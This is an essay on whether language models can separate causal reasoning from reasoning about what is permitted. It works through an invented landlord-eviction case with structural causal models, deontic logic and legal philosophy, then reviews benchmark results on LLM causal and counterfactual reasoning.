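# Whether language models can reason about what is permissible as well as about what causes what

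## What an action would cause and whether it is allowed

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, including what would happen if someone intervened. Normative reasoning means working out what a set of rules requires, forbids or permits. People tend to do both together, but a person or a machine can be good at one and poor at the other. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs both, because it has to predict what each available action will do and determine which of those actions it may take.

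A small invented case keeps the two apart. A landlord wants a flat empty. Her tenant pays his rent and would like to stay, and it is winter. She has four ways of getting him out:

- She can change the locks while he is at work, and the flat is empty within a day.
- She can cut the heating, and he gives up after 21 days of cold.
- She can put the rent up from 1,000 to 1,500 a month, which he cannot afford, and he leaves 30 days after the new rent takes effect.
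- She can go to court, which takes 190 days from the claim to the day she gets the flat back.

The numbers are made up, though the last is close to a real figure. According to Property Industry Eye's *Landlord possession claims rise 6% as repossessions fall*, the median wait between a landlord's claim and repossession was 27.1 weeks, or about 190 days, in the quarter when England's new tenancy law came into force, in May 2026.

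### The flat as a set of equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, stating what fixes its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). The flat needs six variables. The landlord sets four of them directly:

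- L, the locks: 1 if she has changed them, 0 if not. At the start, L = 0.
- H, the heating: 1 for on, 0 for off. At the start, H = 1.
- R, the monthly rent. At the start, R = 1,000.
- C, the court claim: 1 if she has filed one, 0 if not. At the start, C = 0.

The other two depend on these:

- T, the indoor temperature in degrees Celsius: T = 8 + 11 × H.
- V, the vacancy, measured as the number of days until the flat is empty: V is the smallest number on the following list whose condition holds. The list is 1 if L = 1, 21 if T is below 12, 30 if R is above 1,300, and 190 if C = 1. If no condition holds, the tenant stays and V is infinite.

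With the starting values, the flat is at 19 degrees and the tenant stays. The equations depend on unstated background conditions. For example, the equation for T would be wrong if the tenant owned a good electric heater. Similarly, the grill's equations hold only if there is oxygen in the air.

Such a model can be used to answer three kinds of question. *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, calls them seeing, doing and imagining.

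Seeing means inferring something from an observation. For example, a caretaker reads 8 degrees on the hall thermometer and infers that the heating is off, because nothing else in this model makes the flat that cold.

To intervene is to set a variable from outside, which Pearl's notation writes as do(X = x). *External Validity* (2015) gives the procedure, which is to replace the equation for X with the constant x and leave every other equation unchanged. Suppose the landlord takes out the windows "for repair" and the temperature drops to 8, which is do(T = 8). The equation T = 8 + 11 × H no longer applies, so the cold is no evidence about the heating, which is still on. The variables that depend on T still respond to it, so V = 21 because T is below 12. The caretaker's inference from the thermometer was sound when he only observed the cold, but it would be wrong here.

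Imagining means considering a counterfactual, or what would have happened if something had been different. The landlord changed the locks on Monday and the flat was empty on Tuesday. Would it have been empty if she had not changed the locks? To find out, we keep everything else as it was, replace L = 1 with L = 0, and solve again. V is then infinite, so the tenant would still be there.

### The rules

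Now add some rules, also invented:

1. A landlord must not exclude a tenant from the flat.
2. As an exception, a landlord may exclude a tenant if a court has ordered it.
3. As a further exception, a landlord may change the locks if the tenant has abandoned the flat.
4. A landlord must keep the heating on in winter.
5. A landlord may raise the rent after giving 60 days' notice, and not sooner.

One more duty applies only after a breach. A landlord who has wrongly excluded a tenant must restore the tenant's access. A later section covers how a logic should handle exceptions and duties that arise from a breach. The rules are easy enough to apply to the landlord's options when they are stated in plain words.

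| What she does | Intervention | Days until empty | Status under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the locks | do(L = 1) | 1 | Forbidden (rule 1) |
| Cuts the heating | do(H = 0) | 21 | Forbidden in winter (rule 4) |
| Raises the rent at once | do(R = 1,500) | 30 | Forbidden (rule 5) |
| Gives notice, then raises the rent | do(R = 1,500) after 60 days | 60 + 30 = 90 | Permitted (rule 5) |
| Goes to court | do(C = 1) | 190 | Permitted (rule 2 covers the exclusion at the end) |

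The three fastest interventions are forbidden, but the equations don't include these prohibitions. If rule 1 were removed, the model would still give V = 1 for changing the locks. If the rules stayed the same but the tenant were more stubborn, so that he climbed in through a window and held out for a week, V would rise to 7 and changing the locks would still be forbidden. A program that searched the original model for the smallest V would choose to change the locks, and its prediction would be correct. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated robot arm, which reached its goal far more often than it kept to the law when it planned its movements without any legal rules. One could add variables for police and fines to the flat's model, but philosophers have long disputed whether this would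 capture the prohibition or only some consequences of breaking it.

Two interventions with the same result can differ in whether they are allowed. Removing the windows has the same effect on the tenant as cutting the heating, which is 21 days of cold and then an empty flat. But the heating stays on, so rule 4 does not apply, and no other rule on the list clearly does. The model's variables also have to be linked to the terms in the rules. Rule 1 concerns "excluding" a tenant, and the model has no variable by that name, so somebody has to specify that changing the locks counts as excluding him.

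Real law has a similar structure but is more complicated. Section 1 of the *Protection from Eviction Act 1977*, which applies in England, makes it an offence to unlawfully deprive an occupier of his home. The housing charity Shelter's *What is illegal eviction* gives as examples changing the locks while the tenant is out and cutting off the electricity so that he leaves. The Act would probably cover the windows too, because it also prohibits acts likely to interfere with an occupier's "peace or comfort" when the landlord knows, or has reason to believe, that they are likely to drive him out, unless she can show reasonable grounds for them. Invented rule 3 depends only on whether the tenant has really gone, but the Act gives the landlord a defence if she mistakenly believed he had gone and had reasonable cause to believe it. The legal status of the same act can therefore depend on what the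 landlord knew, and the flat's equations have no variable for that.

### Norms, and what "permissible" is relative to

A norm here is a legal, moral or social rule that requires, forbids or permits something. The word is also commonly used for what people usually do. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) record how common a behaviour is separately from how people evaluate it. Their example is cheating, which is widespread although few people would call it permissible. Similarly, rule 1 would still apply even if every landlord in the street changed the locks on unwanted tenants.

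Deontic means concerning obligation, permission and prohibition, and *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines normative reasoning as reasoning with these three notions. Logicians usually take one of them as basic and define the others from it. With O for "it is obligatory that", the standard scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) runs as follows, in the letters O, P and F:

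- Prohibition: F(p) means O(not p). Something is forbidden if its absence is obligatory.
- Permission: P(p) means not O(not p). Something is permissible if its absence is not obligatory, or in other words if it is not forbidden.

On this scheme, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, and whatever is neither obligatory nor forbidden, such as painting the hall green, is optional. The entry also notes that obligation differs from ordinary necessity. Whatever is necessarily true is true, and whatever is true is possible, but neither inference has a counterpart for obligation and permission. A landlord may have a duty to keep the heating on and not do it, and changing the locks does not become permissible because she has done it.

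"Permissible" always means permissible under a stated set of norms, and different sets can conflict. Rule 5 allows the landlord to give 60 days' notice of a rent rise to 1,500 even if her only purpose is to get the tenant out, so the rise is legally permissible in the invented system. Many people would still say that it was morally impermissible to treat a reliable tenant this way. English law partly reflects this view. The government's *Guide to the Renters’ Rights Act* (2025) describes such increases as a "backdoor means of eviction" and says the tenant can ask a tribunal to limit the rent to the market rate. The rent rise has the same effect on V whichever of these norms is applied.

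### World models and language models

The flat's equations are a very simple world model, a learned or written model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the core of a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. It places the part of the system that chooses actions, and the reward that part pursues, outside the world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what the term means and tied its own definition to the physical world. *Agentic World Modeling* also includes software and social life, and it lists norms among the "laws" that a model of social life has to respect.

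A world model doesn't have to be learned, either. *Business World Model* (2026) describes earlier forms of the idea, including the planning programs of classical AI, which needed a model written by hand. In 1971, the computer scientists Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson encoded each action with its preconditions and effects. For changing the locks, a precondition might be that the tenant is out. The action needs this condition to succeed, but the landlord can meet it and still break rule 1.

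A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. According to the summary of published recipes in *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), the initial training text is mostly web pages, along with books, encyclopedias and computer code. It therefore contains many descriptions of what causes what and many statements of what people may and may not do, all in the same words.

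### "Must" and "can"

English uses "can" for both physical possibility and permission, and "must" for both what a goal requires and what one ought to do. "The landlord can change the locks" is true if it means that she has a screwdriver and the tenant is out, but false if it means that she has permission. "She must change the locks" is true if it means that she has to do so to have the flat empty by tomorrow, but false if it means that she has a legal duty to. Olson and Forbus call the first kind of "must" causal necessity and the second normative necessity. In an example they borrow from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, poison may be the means to a killing, but it does not follow that anyone ought to give it.

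Olson and Forbus needed a program to learn norms from sentences, so they used rules that map "must", "should" and "ought to" to obligatory, "cannot" and "must not" to forbidden, and both "can" and "may" to optional. Reading "can" as optional suits an instruction such as "You can eat on the bus". The speaker could have used a stronger word and did not, so the listener may conclude that eating there is neither required nor forbidden. But someone who asks "Can I eat here?" is asking only whether eating is permissible. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) distinguishes "may", which often conveys permission, from "can", which tends towards ability.

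In a set of 235 sentences, the program identified all 100 that introduced a norm or a habit and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 135. Those 135 came from simplified Wikipedia articles and short made-up stories, so the result shows little about sentences where "must" is causal. For example, a program that used only the mapping would interpret "You must change the locks to empty the flat by tomorrow" as a duty to change the locks.

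Linguists have a neater account of "must" and "can", which goes back to Kratzer (1977), *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean*. Kaufmann (2026), *Priority modality*, sets out its later form. On this account, "must" has one meaning, and the context supplies a set of relevant facts and a standard for ranking situations. The facts determine which situations are under consideration, and the standard might be a body of law, a moral code, or somebody's goal or wishes. "Must p" is true if p holds in all the best-ranked situations, and "can p" is true if p holds in at least one of them.

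The facts of the landlord's case are the same on every reading. It is winter, the tenant will not leave by himself, and there are four ways to get him out. If we rank the possible situations by the goal of an empty flat tomorrow, she has changed the locks in all the best ones, so she "must" change them. She has done so in none of the best situations when we rank them by rules 1 to 5 instead, so she "must not".

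One could object that this makes the law just another goal, that of staying within what is permissible. Kaufmann grants that the two readings are hard to distinguish on that view, but points out that grammar can reflect the difference. Two neighbours whose city requires a fence they do not want can say "We need to put up a fence." They would not say "We need a fence", because that suggests that having one is their own aim.

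People usually work out from context which reading is meant, without noticing. It is hard to tell from a language model's word choice whether it does the same. Hart and colleagues found that language models write "should" and "have to" less often than people do, and they caution that the same form can have different functions in different contexts, so counting these words does not measure how often a text expresses obligations. Finding out requires testing models on both causal and normative questions with known answers.

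Can language models describe causes correctly, including what an intervention would change? Can they reason correctly from norms to what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given case? A legal ontology is a formal, machine-readable account of the categories and relations used in legal rules. Can such an ontology connect a model that predicts V = 1 to a rule about excluding tenants?

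## Whether permissibility is one more fact that a world model can hold

The flat's equations gave the right number of days for a lockout but not whether the landlord may carry one out. An obvious remedy is to put more into the model. Statutes, court rulings and fines are part of the world too, and a model without them would predict landlords and tenants badly. One could therefore argue as follows:

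1. A good enough world model includes institutional facts, meaning facts that hold because people accept certain rules. Examples are who owns the flat, which statutes are in force, what the courts have ruled and what penalties they impose.
2. Those facts fix what the law permits.
3. So the model already settles what is legally permissible, and it needs no separate body of norms.

The first steps in building such a model are easy. Let S be 1 while rule 1 (a landlord must not exclude a tenant) is in force, and 0 if the legislature has repealed it. Let J be 1 if a court has ordered the tenant out, and G be 1 if the tenant has abandoned the flat. The variable U, for unlawful exclusion, then has the equation U = 1 if L = 1, S = 1, J = 0 and G = 0, and U = 0 otherwise.

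If the landlord changes the locks on a tenant who still lives there, V = 1 and U = 1. If we also intervene on the law with do(S = 0), V is still 1, because the tenant is still locked out, but U drops to 0. The extended model can therefore answer a question about a change in the law, which the original model could not express.

So the premise about institutional facts seems to hold, at least for rules this simple. But the equation for U only restates rule 1 and its two exceptions in another notation, and whoever wrote it had to read the rules first. Could U have been derived from the other facts in the model without that equation? And what, if anything, does U = 1 imply about what the landlord should do?

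### From "is" to "ought"

The classic doubt comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morals reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then suddenly switch to what ought and ought not to be. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it could follow from the relations expressed by "is" and "is not".

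Earlier in the section, Hume gave the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling and eventually kills the parent tree. Cause and effect are related in the same way when a child murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Similarly, if a storm blows in the windows of the flat, T drops to 8 and V = 21, just as if the landlord had taken them out, but nobody has done anything wrong. Hume expected the reply that the child chooses and the sapling doesn't, and he answered that a choice is only a different cause of the same relations. That dismisses the choice too quickly, since a causal model can include the landlord's choice as a variable, and the choice may well matter legally. But that variable would be one more fact about her, and we would still need a rule to establish why it matters.

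Philosophers usually restate Hume's complaint as the logical claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. For example, a landlord changes the locks when her tenant has not moved out and no court has ordered him to. These facts alone do not entail that she ought to let him back in, because that conclusion also requires a rule about when landlords may lock tenants out.

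In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that this claim is false as it stands. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, presents Prior's argument as a dilemma, which can be illustrated with the flat instead of Prior's own example. From "It is winter" one can validly infer "Either it is winter or the landlord ought to let the tenant back in", since a true statement stays true whatever one adds after "or". If the longer sentence is normative, a norm has followed from a fact. If it isn't, then it and "It is not winter" are both factual, and together they entail that the landlord ought to let the tenant back in, so a norm has again followed from facts.

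Nobody would use this to find out what the landlord's duties are, and the repairs to Hume's claim explain why. In his own repair, from 1989, Pigden argues that the validity of the first inference doesn't depend on the "ought". The inference would still be valid if it ended with "or the landlord is a hedgehog" instead.

Russell's repair uses standard deontic logic, the textbook system in which "it ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every ideal world. If we keep all the facts the same and change only which worlds count as ideal, "It is winter" remains true, but "The landlord ought to let the tenant back in" may become false. Russell proved that premises immune to such changes never entail a conclusion that is sensitive to them, unless the premises guarantee the conclusion's truth whichever worlds are ideal. Prior's first inference falls under this exception. In the second, the "either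 … or" premise is itself sensitive to which worlds are ideal, so the premises were not purely descriptive.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected to an earlier version, arguing that Hume's claim is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This entailment does follow from the ideal-worlds picture, but it is harmless here because nobody can breach an obligation to do what is bound to happen.

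The theorem counts less against the argument about world models than one might expect. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell derives it as one instance of a more general result about such barriers. Another instance is that statements about the past never entail substantive statements about the future. As Pigden points out, nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future. He adds that moral facts might depend entirely on non-moral ones even though logic does not connect them. The same could be true of law, so institutional facts might still determine what is permitted if something other than logic, such as the meaning of a word or an accepted rule, connects the two.

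### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle thought that meaning could do it. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, used a promise to pay five dollars. Here is the same derivation with a promise by the landlord:

1. She uttered the words "I hereby promise to let you stay until April."
2. She promised to let him stay until April.
3. She placed herself under an obligation to let him stay until April.
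4. She is under an obligation to let him stay until April.
5. She ought to let him stay until April.

The move to line 2 needs ordinary facts, such as that she was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. Line 3 follows because promising is, by definition, placing oneself under an obligation. The last two moves hold "other things being equal", which Searle took to mean that nobody can in fact give a reason why the obligation is void or why she ought not to keep her word.

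Hage (2013), in *Juridical Acts and the Gap between Is and Ought*, reran the derivation with contracts in place of promises, which are closer to a tenancy, and found no problem with it. Orders and permissions can work in a similar way. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, argues that a speaker with authority can create a norm by saying something. For example, a landlord can permit a tenant to keep a dog by telling him that he may, but a neighbour cannot.

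In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden discusses an objection by the philosophers James and Judith Thomson to the phrase "other things being equal" in Searle's argument. Knowing that other things are equal requires knowing that no more important duty overrides the promise, which looks like a moral premise. Pigden thinks this objection blocks the derivation of line 5 but does not defeat Searle's argument, because "If nothing overrides her promise, she ought to keep it" would itself be a substantive moral conclusion.

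He prefers Richard Hare's reply that the derivation only shows what the landlord ought to do according to the rules of promising. Similarly, if Carlsen has put Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to get out of check according to the rules of chess, but whether anyone should play by those rules is a separate matter. Searle had considered a related objection, that an anthropologist could go through all five lines and mean only "according to these people, she ought to". He replied that one can construct a parallel argument about what people say, but that the original, taken literally, is still valid.

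Hare's reply seems right about moral obligation. But the qualified conclusion is enough for legal permissibility, because permissibility is relative to a stated set of norms. Rule 1 is in force, the tenant had not left, and no court had ordered him out. These facts establish that the lockout was forbidden under the rules, but not whether the landlord, or a machine acting for her, should follow the rules.

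### Predicting what a court will do

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes offered a way to treat U = 1 as an ordinary fact, though it may still seem a peculiar one. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he advised looking at the law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him, and defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, we could replace U with the probability that a court would rule against the landlord, and a world model is the right tool for estimating that. As an account of what clients want from lawyers, Holmes's view is persuasive.

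The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against this kind of view in *The Concept of Law* (1961), on the ground that a judge cannot decide a case by predicting her own decision. Suppose the judge in the landlord's case consults a world model, which forecasts that she will rule for the tenant. The forecast may be accurate, but it gives her no reason to rule that way. Her reason is that the landlord broke rule 1. Holmes was arguably talking to future advisers, and a lower court may well try to predict what a higher one would do, but those predictions are only worth making because some judges are applying rules.

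Hart also noted that we can say without contradiction that someone has a duty but no chance of being punished for breaching it, perhaps because he has bribed the police. This would be a contradiction if the duty were just the likelihood of punishment.

Hart's other point is about how people use rules. An observer could watch traffic for months and learn that drivers usually stop when the light turns red, much as one learns that dark clouds bring rain. But the observer would miss that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and that they criticise people who don't and think the criticism justified. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules. A world model can include it up to a point, by predicting that neighbours will be indignant about a lockout, but predicting indignation is different from having grounds for it.

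The difference matters for a planner. Suppose a landlord would gain 3,000 in extra rent by locking out a tenant, with a one-in-ten chance of a 20,000 fine. The expected fine is 2,000, so a planner that represents the law only as a forecast of fines will treat the fine as a price and change the locks. Hart observed that a fine and a tax may take the same amount of money from someone, but only the fine is a response to a breach of duty.

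### Whether the facts fix the law

Suppose the landlord cuts the heating, which rule 4 forbids. After 21 days the tenant gives up and moves out. The landlord then changes the locks. Rule 3 allows this if the tenant has abandoned the flat, which he has. In the extended model G = 1, so U = 0. Was changing the locks lawful?

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real case of this kind, *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court had to decide whether a man could inherit under the will of the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court ruled against him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law, although their authority doesn't come from a vote in a legislature, and that judges have to weigh them against each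 other. *Law's Empire* (1986) argues that to find out what the law is, a judge must look for the principles that fit past decisions and also show them in their best moral light. If Dworkin was right, two people could agree on every statute and ruling ever made and still have to argue about fairness to settle whether the landlord's lock change was lawful.

Dworkin argued against legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends ultimately on social facts and not on its moral merits. In a postscript published after his death, Hart accepted that judges may have to consult morality, but only when the standards they share for identifying law include a moral test. It is a social fact that they share those standards. Joseph Raz took the stricter view that the law contains only what one can identify from its sources without moral argument. When the sources don't settle a question, a judge has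 to make new law, perhaps for moral reasons.

These replies defend positivism better than they defend the claim that a world model already settles what is permissible. On Hart's version, institutional facts determine that a moral test applies, but the result may depend on a moral question that those facts don't settle. On Raz's version, institutional facts fix all existing law, but there may be no settled law on the point until a judge decides the case. Vague terms such as "reasonable grounds" raise a similar problem. None of these writers would have had any doubt about the original lockout, where the tenant was simply at work. The premise that institutional facts fix what the law permits still holds for clear cases like that one.

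### Norms and statements about norms

A legislator with the necessary authority can use the sentence "You may not change the locks" to lay down a norm, and a lawyer can use it to tell a client that the norm exists. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in *Norm and Action* (1963). The lawyer states a norm-proposition, which is true or false depending on whether the norm is in force. People can enact, repeal, obey or break the norm itself, but it is neither true nor false.

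The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón showed in 1969 that rules and descriptions of rules need different logics. None of the five rules forbids the landlord to remove the windows, so removing them is permissible in the sense of "not forbidden". But none of them expressly allows it either, so a lawyer would be wrong to say that the rules give her permission if he meant that one of them expressly allows it. A badly drafted code could even forbid and allow the same act, and a lawyer could report this without contradicting himself, because he would only be describing the code.

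Suppose a landlord in England asks a language model about her plan to lock out a tenant, and it answers, "Lockouts are illegal here." This is a norm-proposition. It is true because of the Protection from Eviction Act, and we can check it like any other fact. The model hasn't forbidden anything, and her duty would have been the same if it had wrongly answered that lockouts were legal. A judge who orders her to give the tenant a key by Friday does change her duties. We also can't infer from the correct answer what the system would do if it controlled the building's electronic locks, since an agent can know a rule and ignore it.

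Even "You must not change the locks" may be only a report. Raz gave the example of someone who tells a vegetarian friend at a dinner party not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The advice is right from the friend's point of view, and a speaker who eats meat can give it sincerely.

U works in the same way. U = 1 means that the rules in force forbid this exclusion, which is a fact like any other in the model. A planner that minimizes V will not use this fact unless someone also instructs it to consider only actions for which U = 0. That instruction is itself a norm, and adding more facts to the model does not supply it.

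The psychologists Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird hold, in *Emotion, Belief, and the Words of the Law*, that only epistemic possibilities, those that depend on knowledge of the world, can be tested empirically. They argue that observation can show whether citizens pay taxes, but not whether they ought to. Deontic claims rest on precepts, policies and written law, and ultimately on how people feel about them.

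In their first experiment, 20 psychology students in Turin rated 18 rules from the Italian Civil Code, such as the duty of an outgoing building administrator to hand over all the documents, and 18 factual versions of the same sentences without the word for "must". They rated how probable each sentence was, from "impossible" to "certain", and how much they liked it. The students tended to prefer the rules they rated as more probable, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean the same order on both scales, 0 no relation). For the factual versions the correlation was 0.17, which could easily be chance. In a second group of 20 students, who knew that the rules came from the Code, the correlations were 0.36 for the rules and 0.17 for the factual versions.

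These experiments are small, and they measure what people believe, not what could be tested. We may well be unable to observe whether administrators *ought* to hand over the documents, but we can find out whether the Civil Code requires it by reading the Code. If they had taken the question in this second sense, the students who knew the source could have marked every rule "certain", whatever they felt about it. The correlation suggests that many of them instead judged whether the rule was a good one. Johnson-Laird's claim is therefore plausible for norms but too strong for norm-propositions, which are what a world model would hold.

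### Why moral permissibility is harder

A statute has a text and a date, and a court can rule authoritatively on what it means. Morality has no legislature or final court of appeal, so it is hard to say which institutional fact a variable for moral permissibility would record.

Moral permissibility does not seem to depend on public opinion, though that is the obvious candidate for a fact that could settle it. If the legislature repeals rule 1, lockouts stop being illegal under it. If an intervention made everybody in the country approve of locking tenants out in winter, the model would correctly predict fewer complaints, but most of us would say that lockouts were still wrong and that the country had become a worse place. Hart similarly observed that nobody can make an act morally right by passing a resolution, although a law can be changed by enactment.

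Philosophers disagree about whether moral permissibility is a fact that a world model could hold. A relativist who identifies morality with a particular society's code can treat it as an institutional fact, but then has trouble explaining how a reformer could be right that her own society's code is mistaken. Hume wrote that however closely you examine a murder, you will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and that the vice appears when you notice your own disapproval. A world model could include facts about people's disapproval, but they would differ from one person to the next. Many moral realists believe that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, a complete description of reality would include them, but there is no agreed way to establish what they are.

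In practice, a modeller can easily record that rule 5 permits the rent rise after notice, but she would have to decide for herself whether the rise is morally wrong before she could write an equation for that.

### Where writers on world models put norms

Recent papers on world models differ on where norms belong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines world models in physical terms, which leaves no obvious place for a variable like U, although the paper also discusses extending them beyond physical environments.

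Chu and colleagues count norms among the laws of the social world. They hold that shared conventions about how people should behave help govern what happens there. This view has some merit, since a tenant who finds the locks changed will probably call the council or a lawyer, and a simulation in which nobody reacts is a bad one. Chu and colleagues include a promise broken without consequence among the errors they list.

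But they also list ignoring established social norms as an error, and they compare such errors to objects passing through each other in a physical simulation. The analogy fails because people do break norms. A simulation in which the landlord illegally changes the locks may be accurate, while one in which she walks through a closed door is wrong. A model that could never simulate a breach could not warn anyone about one. Norms matter for prediction because they influence what people do, and for planning because they rule out some of the options. It would be better to represent these roles separately.

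Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, come closer to doing so. They define a world as a tuple (E, R, S, A, T, C), where E is a set of entities, R the relations among them, S the possible states, A the admissible actions, T the function that gives the next state, and C a set of "constraints or norms" that restrict states and transitions. The same model therefore holds both what actions lead to, in T, and what the norms restrict, in C. They also treat normativity as one of six dimensions on which worlds differ. Explicit rules govern businesses, finance and games, while other worlds run mainly on physics or chance. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina recommend an explicit shared model chiefly for rule-governed worlds.

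In their design for business software, agents can change the state only through declared operations, so the designers can make a forbidden payment impossible. This is sensible for a ledger but would not work for the flat, because the landlord has a screwdriver and can do things she is not permitted to do. C combines hard constraints, which nobody can violate, with norms, which people often violate. A model of landlords would have to separate the two.

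In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, draws the sharpest division between causal and legal reasoning. Bakshi places causal reasoning at a "computational" level and legal reasoning at a "normative and procedural" one, and argues that neither reduces to the other. This extends the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about sciences such as economics, whose categories can take many different physical forms. For example, a landlord can evict someone by changing the lock, turning off the heating or playing loud music every night, and these acts share no physical feature that would pick out evictions and nothing else. A system could therefore become much better at predicting how locks and radiators behave without becoming any better at recognising an eviction.

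Bakshi's argument is a good reason to expect that a model could have one ability without the other. It implies that a description of locks and radiators does not by itself yield the category of eviction, so somebody has to supply rules that connect them. But legal status may still depend on the facts, and a world model may still be able to include it. Economists' models include money, which also takes many physical forms.

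## How well language models reason about causes and interventions

Language models need help with some kinds of causal reasoning as well as with legal rules. They have read many accounts of what happens when somebody turns off the heating or raises the rent, and any recent model will predict that a tenant is likely to leave a freezing flat. But many causal questions require more than knowing a familiar effect, and on some of them the best models of autumn 2026 still fail about half the time.

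### Pearl's three levels

The formal names for seeing, doing and imagining are association, intervention and counterfactual. Pearl ranks them as three levels, because each takes more to answer than the one below. Here is a question about the flat at each level:

- Association: the flat has a brand-new lock. Is it more likely than its neighbours to be empty? Probably, because landlords often change the locks after a tenant moves out.
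- Intervention: if the landlord changes the lock today, will the flat be empty tomorrow? The pattern on the street doesn't settle this, since in those flats the tenants left first. The flat's equations do, with V = 1.
- Counterfactual: the landlord cut the heating seven weeks ago and the tenant is still there. Would he have left by now if she had cut it a month earlier?

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *CauSim* that a counterfactual takes one more step than an intervention. Before setting the variable, we have to infer from what happened which background conditions must have held. The flat's equations predict that the tenant leaves after 21 days of cold, so if he has stayed for seven weeks, something in the background must be different. Perhaps he owns a good electric heater. If so, he would probably have stayed after an earlier cut too, although 21 days is still the right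 prediction for a tenant we know nothing about.

In a September 2026 survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu found few tests of the upper levels of causal reasoning, interventions ("What if I do...?") and counterfactuals ("What if I had done...?"). Most of the tests they reviewed require a model to identify what a text states or implies about causes, including which event was to blame. A later section covers judgements of blame.

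### Are language models "causal parrots"?

In 2023 Matej Zečević and three colleagues argued that language models "may talk causality but are not causal", and called them causal parrots. On this view, a model that predicts that cold will make a tenant move out is repeating causal claims from its training text, and it would be unable to reason about a system that nobody had written about. The argument predates models that routinely work through a problem step by step before answering, so it needs to be tested on them.

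CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels of causal reasoning. Each question describes which variables affect which, and usually gives some probabilities. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used it to produce 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 55.5% of them right, little better than chance, while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, got 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

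But the same researchers found that the questions contain shortcuts. In many questions about the effect of a treatment, one can find the answer just by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% using only surface features such as the length of the question and which of two numbers was larger. A formal solution requires the background conditions and the description of the causal structure, but deleting them lowered the scores of five frontier models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the shortcuts from CLadder questions that have circulated online since 2023.

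This makes a high CLadder score weak evidence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason causally. GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% when it answered directly and 91.7% when it reasoned first. The training data were presumably the same in both cases, so exposure to old questions doesn't easily explain the difference, although a model might also need a few steps to apply a shortcut. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, even GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, which is chance level. Clarke and colleagues used a one-word prompt format for that test, which may partly explain the low score.

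A cleaner test uses newly created causal systems. Astorga and colleagues had GPT-5 write small structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Some programs use four-letter nonsense words as variable names, and others use medical terms. The model under test reads the program and an intervention or counterfactual question, then has to give the resulting value of every variable the equations determine, so it is unlikely to succeed by luck. GPT-5.5 answered 44.73% of the questions correctly for the nonsense systems and 60.88% for the medical ones.

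A model that only repeated patterns from its training text would have got almost nothing right on the nonsense systems, so the strong version of the objection is wrong about GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was still wrong more than half the time, even though it was given all the rules. Its higher medical score might mean that it relied on familiar words, or that the medical programs were easier. Training on similar systems also helped a good deal. It raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 14.73% to 39.18% on the nonsense systems, and from 18.26% to 31.07% on the medical systems, which it had not trained on. In practice, a model that can run Python could run the program and read off the answer.

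Most real counterfactual questions have no underlying program that determines the answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They graded the explanations because such questions have no single right answer. GPT-5.4 split each response into claims and causal links, checked whether the text supported each link, and separately scored the response against a list of requirements for that question. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 56.33. Among responses that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step.

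These scores are weaker evidence about parroting than the results on the nonsense programs, because the questions came from public websites such as Quora and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, and the models may have read discussions of them. The grader also comes from the same family as the top-scoring model, although its final scores correlated well with those of human judges (0.83, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

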